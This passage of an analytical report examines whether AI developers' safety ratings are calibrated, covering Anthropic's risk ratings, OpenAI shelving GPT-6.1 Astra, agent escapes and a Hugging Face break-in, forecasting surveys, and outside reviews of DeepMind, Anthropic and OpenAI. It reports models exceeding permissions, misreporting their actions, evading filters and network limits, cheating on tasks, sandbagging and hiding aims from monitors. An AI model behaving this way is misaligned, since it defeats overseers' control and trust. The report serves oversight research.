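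The July rating appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified its three incidents. Opus 5 wasn't involved in any of them. The card's summary bases the rating largely on Anthropic's earlier rating of very low risk for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and on the absence of new concerning tendencies in Opus 5. This is a reasonable way to compare two models, but if the rating for Fable 5 was too low, the one for Opus 5 probably was too.

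The change to "low" doesn't show that "very low" was a mistake. Opus 5.5 is a different model and may be riskier, or Anthropic may have learned from the incidents or started using the words differently. Nobody can score either rating without knowing what event it refers to, over what period, and what probability it stands for. Even if the ratings were numerical probabilities, a single year without serious harm would barely test them.

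Some of the information behind the ratings is more precise than the ratings themselves. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found that fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked contained attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic could predict this percentage for its next model and publish the result.

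Anthropic's public statements also became less confident between August and September. In mid-August, it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, its leaders urged AI companies to slow the development of new models. These positions are compatible, since a company can trust its own safeguards and still worry about the whole industry. But together with the new rating, the change makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders simply ignored bad news.

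### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model because of internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes exceeded its permissions and didn't always report its actions truthfully. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety tests that OpenAI didn't name.

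OpenAI may have expected a better result, because it had claimed in a safety overview of that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. That claim is in some doubt. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI and the Institute could both be correct, because one model can stay within its scope more often than another in ordinary work but less often in a hacking exercise.

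OpenAI received the feedback on GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use the model. It already knew to look for faults of this kind, and they were common enough to show up in tests. The faults were also partly a side effect of persistence, which OpenAI wanted. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that the company had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

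Shelving a model weeks before its release is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's judgement can change when test results are bad, but not that it is calibrated. Since OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody will find out how much harm it would have done. The decision also came after months of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents, when releasing a model with known faults would have been unusually embarrassing.

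OpenAI also seems to have become faster at noticing escapes. On 20 September, an agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had added monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. But this is only one case, and detection times can be measured only for escapes that someone noticed, so it doesn't show that monitoring now catches most escapes.

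### What can be scored

| Case | What the developer believed | Who found the fault | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents | Tests could safely continue | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 days after the break-in began, 55 after the first unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Claude had no internet access | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | About three months |
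| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model would be ready for October | OpenAI's own testers | None, since they found it before release |
| Claude Opus 5 | Risk was "very low" | Nobody has shown the rating to be wrong | Not applicable |

In the first two cases, the developers believed a test was safer than it was. But the cases in the table aren't enough to draw a calibration curve, a chart that compares stated probabilities with how often the events happened. The developers stated no probabilities, and the table includes only cases that made the news. If OpenAI had correctly judged hundreds of other tests to be safe, an estimate of a 1% chance of failure per test could have been about right.

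Even one of these cases would have been more informative if developers had stated a probability beforehand. If on 7 July one OpenAI engineer had put the chance of agents reaching the internet within a week at 1% and another had put it at 30%, the escape would have favoured the second estimate by 30 to one. A week without an escape would have favoured the first by only about 1.4 to one.

OpenAI publishes some numerical forecasts. In the GPT-5.6 system card, for example, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the company's rules on harassment, and that the model would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent how much work it had completed. OpenAI made these forecasts with the simulation method that Williams and colleagues had tested on GPT-5.4. But it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since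 changed the method too much. It promised to prioritise such checks. Until it carries them out, readers can't track the forecasts' accuracy from one model to the next.

### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score than safety judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict AI's score on a hard coding benchmark. The median forecast was 14%, and a model later scored 33%.

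In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions, gave an average estimate of 2.3%, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Both groups underestimated AI progress on these questions. Two results don't prove a general bias. But underestimating capability can make a safety judgement too optimistic, because a developer who thinks a model can't find a way past a barrier will think the barrier is safe. OpenAI writes that its controls in July reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and Anthropic concluded that it has to change how it assesses such threats as models improve. If underestimating capability was part of the problem, developers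 could make some of their safety judgements more accurate by comparing their capability forecasts with the results.

### Surveys of AI researchers

If developers are too optimistic, people who work at AI companies might rate the risk of catastrophe lower than outsiders do. The best-known surveys don't test this directly.

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and gave different groups different versions of the question.

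| Event | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause such an outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Random differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a firm probability in mind and were influenced by the wording.

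Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. The organisers paid respondents and revealed little about the content in advance, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk. This helps, but the other 85% might still have answered quite differently. The sample also mixed university researchers with company employees, and publishing a paper doesn't give someone a say in whether a company releases a model.

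In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their attitudes instead of probabilities. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read the arguments.

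The 2022 tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, most of whom didn't work on AI. The figures are median estimates for the period up to 2100.

| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

In this tournament, the people closer to the technology were much more worried than the outsiders. But the institute didn't recruit its experts at random. About 42% of the experts across all topics, which included risks such as nuclear war, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The tournament therefore can't show what typical AI researchers think, let alone what the managers of AI companies think.

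Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly brought the groups closer together. When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how high they rated the long-term risk. With only a few years of results, it could easily have missed a weak relationship. But for now, nobody can defend a high or low estimate of extinction risk by arguing that the people who hold it made better short-term forecasts.

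### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter expressing concern about AI. This is strong evidence that not everyone who builds AI is optimistic about it. Signing could harm their careers, so many of them were probably sincere.

We can't tell from the letter what the average employee believes. If the companies had 11,000 employees between them, then 10% of them signed, but some of the rest may have been equally worried and afraid to say so. The signatures also don't show how likely the signers thought a catastrophe was, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both think the letter was justified.

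The letter is also compatible with the selection of optimists, since the signatories may not be the people who decide what to release. A company could check whether its decision-makers are more optimistic by asking everyone involved in a release for an anonymous estimate of the risk, then comparing the decision-makers' estimates with everyone else's.

### Are such probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They regard these estimates as personal judgements because there is no record of similar cases and no well-tested theory. They think that writing these judgements as percentages makes them look more scientific than they are.

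Their objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts people owes them reasons they can examine, and somebody's hunch that the risk is 10% isn't one. They also warn that if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability can appear to justify almost any restriction. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

The tournament and the surveys support much of this. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight, and rewording a question doubled the median answer. A government can't use these numbers to decide whether to adopt a policy that makes sense at a 3% risk but not at 0.4%.

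One reply is that many decisions don't require much precision. Suppose a safeguard is worth having if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.1%. The experts' estimate of 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% are both above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. It would matter for a much more expensive safeguard that is worth having only if the chance is above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both estimates might be far too high, and nothing in the forecasting record rules this out.

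But governments can't avoid the question by ignoring the numbers, because allowing a company to release a model also implies a belief about how dangerous it is. If nobody states a probability, the decision may depend on a phrase such as "very low", which is also a judgement and is even harder to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for smaller harms, which happen often enough to count. For example, there were six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, an observed frequency of about one in 23,500. The test conditions were unusual, so this rate can't be applied directly to ordinary use. But a developer could use such rates to predict how often its next model will attempt a break-in under the same conditions, and a regulator could check the prediction within months.

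## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims

Outsiders can check whether a developer's reasons support a rating such as "very low", even though nobody can yet score the rating itself. Reviewers have done this for safety reports by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they had very different amounts of access.

### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that, to do so, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in DeepMind's tests, the company concluded that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

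*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

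The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. They then asked which harms the case covered and which decision it was meant to support. They also built a system model, a simplified description of the AI and its surroundings, with details such as which tools the AI can use and who checks its work.

Next they looked for risk pathways, the sequences of events through which the model could cause severe harm. In some, the current model weakens Google's safeguards and a later model takes advantage of this. This could happen even if the current model has no bad aims, because staff could come to rely on it too much. A safety case that covers only what one model can do by itself would miss such a pathway.

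Two reviewers checked every step of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. In one, the team argued that the tests couldn't show what DeepMind claimed, and in another that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight. In the third, the team argued that testing a product is never enough in industries such as aviation, where companies must also show that they have a sound process for building it.

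### Undefined terms

DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case, and in another paper its researchers had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The term "internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Android and Gmail. A model that helps with a research experiment can do much less damage than one that helps update Android. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or its memory and tools as well.

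DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but didn't name any measurable sign that the conclusion no longer held. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and the ability to work out what other people believe both make a product more useful. DeepMind was therefore trying to improve some of the abilities that its safety case assumed were weak.

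It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of their criticisms are too demanding, though readers would still need to know what "severe harm" means. The reviewers also thought the safety case was unusually explicit for the industry and that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

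### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers' most specific challenge was to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had argued by analogy that, since ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill.

Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary controls without any need for exceptional stealth.

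CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither company was sabotaged, so the accidents don't show how much stealth a saboteur would need. A saboteur has to find a harmful change that the checks will miss, and may have to try several times without making anyone suspicious.

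DeepMind's oversight may be stricter than CrowdStrike's, but DeepMind hadn't described it in enough detail for outsiders to compare the two. The accidents show that the premise needs better support than an analogy, though they don't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Stating how strong the evidence is

The reviewers also tried to judge how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims. They used confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

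likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks dangerous stealth abilities, and offers as evidence that the model failed a stealth test. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. One reviewer thinks a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 19. Another worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, and thinks a capable model would fail 50% of the time, so her ratio is 1.9. If both reviewers started at even odds, the first is now 95% confident in the claim and the second about 66%. They can't determine from the test result whose assumption about sandbagging is right.

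Barrett and colleagues sorted their main findings into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of reporting such numbers, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in real use. Their findings on situational awareness were similar. The two people who did this work said that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the results weren't directly useful.

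The reviewers recommend asking developers how confident they are in their main claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. DeepMind listed some defeaters (reasons its argument might fail) but didn't estimate how likely they were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

A developer could give each defeater a probability. If it lists five at 2% each, the chance that at least one is true is at most 10%, whether or not they are independent. Littlewood and Strigini's cautious method counts every such case as a failure, so the developer can claim a risk of at most 10% if the argument is otherwise sound. That bound is often too high to be useful, but it shows how much more evidence the developer needs to rule out each defeater.

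### The reviewers have no answer key either

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system wasn't safe, to counteract the builders' tendency to look for evidence that it is. But the lawsuit experiment suggests that taking a side can bias a reviewer too. Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the review method they used, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it worked.

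No outcome so far could show whether the reviewers were right, because they concluded that the argument was inadequate, and an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion. Researchers could also use planted faults to help check reviewers' judgement, by giving several teams a mixture of flawed and sound safety cases.

Such a test could also show whether four person-months are necessary. The team members, especially the more experienced ones, already had many of the doubts when they first read the safety case on their own. The reviewers write that if they had been in regular contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

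### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more contact with Anthropic. It reviewed three of the company's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. In each case it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had objections to the evidence.

| METR's review | Claim under review | METR's view of the claim | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | The models might hide misaligned aims without reasoning about them in writing |
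| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Evaluation awareness may have weakened the tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do |
| May 2026 | The risk that Opus 4.6 causes a catastrophe by automating research is very low | Agreed | Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish this |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft, a critique by one of its own teams and written answers to a list of questions. METR also wanted to interview staff who hadn't seen those answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

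METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its models' chain of thought, since such pressure could teach the models to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the final version listed 12 issues, three of them significant and some of them new. Anthropic's team wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with its reviewers but didn't endorse every concern. It thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements.

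Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR dropped or softened some others because of what Anthropic told it privately, which readers can't check. Anthropic had made five redactions in its report, and METR thought that publishing the redacted text wouldn't have improved the public's understanding much. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but didn't, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained its models.

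METR remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It noted that the model had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous version, though the set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. If Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behaviour, they might also have missed more serious behaviour.

METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is very little evidence about a rare catastrophe, but it is better evidence about the model's abilities, because many people had tried to use the model for difficult work without producing any dramatic new demonstration of what it could do.

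METR's conclusions are as hard to score as Anthropic's, but METR has asked for claims that could turn out to be wrong. In 2025 it recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, and in March 2026 it complained of a lack of testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could do.

### Sixteen survey answers

The May review was about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, especially AI research, which might speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Most of Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to show what the model couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

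Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so, but three had initially answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In March, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers to negative. More information provided for its next review showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the objection from its updated review.

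METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes other problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

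Contacting only the employees with worrying answers could also bias the result. If four people misread the question, two might give answers that are too worrying and two might give answers that are too reassuring. Following up with only the first two would correct their mistakes but leave the other two mistakes in the count. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone.

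METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. A reader who learns only that METR agreed could easily think that Anthropic's argument had passed the review.

### Outsiders at OpenAI after the break-in

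According to its *Featured Research* page, METR published a brief investigation on 26 August 2026 of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the Hugging Face break-in. Like other accident investigators, METR was examining a known incident, so it already knew roughly where to look.

METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, also looked for weaknesses OpenAI didn't yet know about. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

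These findings are easier to confirm than a risk estimate, because OpenAI's engineers can reproduce a vulnerability and check whether a repair works. They also show that a system's builders can miss its faults even when they know it well. But OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the review, so it might have later found some of these faults on its own.

California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI can contest this accusation in court. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an invited reviewer could only request.

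### Pledges of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five requirements.

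Outside evaluators should be independent, so developers shouldn't own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they find. Developers should also invite several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Methods, access and findings should be disclosed with only limited redactions. Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

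The letter doesn't ask for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluators, although this was part of the system that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts are concerned about developers choosing their own evaluators, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

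Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, which makes the terms closer to the Forum's conditions than those of METR's earlier reviews. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

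METR has more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans another test of the monitoring system. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

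| Arrangement | Outside staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One from each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions themselves |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
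| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

### What critics say about OpenAI's terms

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

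This could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of an early warning that an evaluator with access to internal messages might have noticed. A worried employee might also hesitate to speak if the company would learn about the conversation first.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

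OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations, but that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, because the agreements give outsiders more access to OpenAI than they had before but less than Altman promised.

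Goodfire's position shows how hard it can be to judge independence. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is true, Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but it may still want OpenAI as a customer.

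These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can end them or offer worse terms next time. Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory audits from 2028. As in Gujarat, mandatory audits will help much more if the law also protects the auditor's independence.

### Evidence that readers can't see

METR began another investigation at Anthropic before it got employee-level access. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to understand each new model before the next arrives.

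Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

That is a real danger, but it is also a convenient reason for a company about to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details.

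The investigation also suggests that outsiders can misjudge a developer when they lack its data. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the reviewers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's most recent published estimate was a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 with the same index of test scores, because it also included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but outsiders couldn't have made METR's calculation without Anthropic's data.

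### Reviewers who need to be invited back

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. But AI companies give it the model access and free usage it needs. A reviewer in this position could become more lenient even without payment, because a developer can stop inviting it.

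METR's record is partly reassuring. It publicly criticised Anthropic's survey, and Anthropic later gave it more access than any other evaluator, so criticism of the evidence hasn't ended the relationship. METR agreed with the developer's conclusion in all three of its reviews, so it is harder to know what would happen if it rejected one. Its agreement also doesn't show whether it was honest or lenient, because either kind of reviewer would have agreed if the risks were very low.

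Evaluators and developers may also share blind spots. They use similar tests, worry about similar scenarios and often read the same research. METR challenged an important shared assumption when it argued that Anthropic's tests might not work on a model that recognises them as tests. But METR relied on public reports and its own tests of the model, which could miss an ability that the model was hiding. OpenAI's four evaluators use a wider range of methods, but each has its own task, so if one misses a fault, the others may not check for it.

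A review can also make people more confident than they should be. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time for and leave other areas unexamined. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them.

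If Apollo's six-person team works full time for four months, it will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, about six times the effort Barrett and colleagues put into one published safety case. Whether this is enough depends on how much the team tries to cover. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers avoid assuming that unexamined areas are safe.

Developers also know things that outsiders don't, and some outside criticism is mistaken. METR withdrew several objections after Anthropic explained what it had done, and Barrett and colleagues might have withdrawn some of theirs if DeepMind had shown them more. This is a good reason to give reviewers better access and let developers reply before publication, but a weaker reason to rely on the developer alone, because Anthropic had its training records all along and still told METR at first that the pressure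 on its models' reasoning was negligible.
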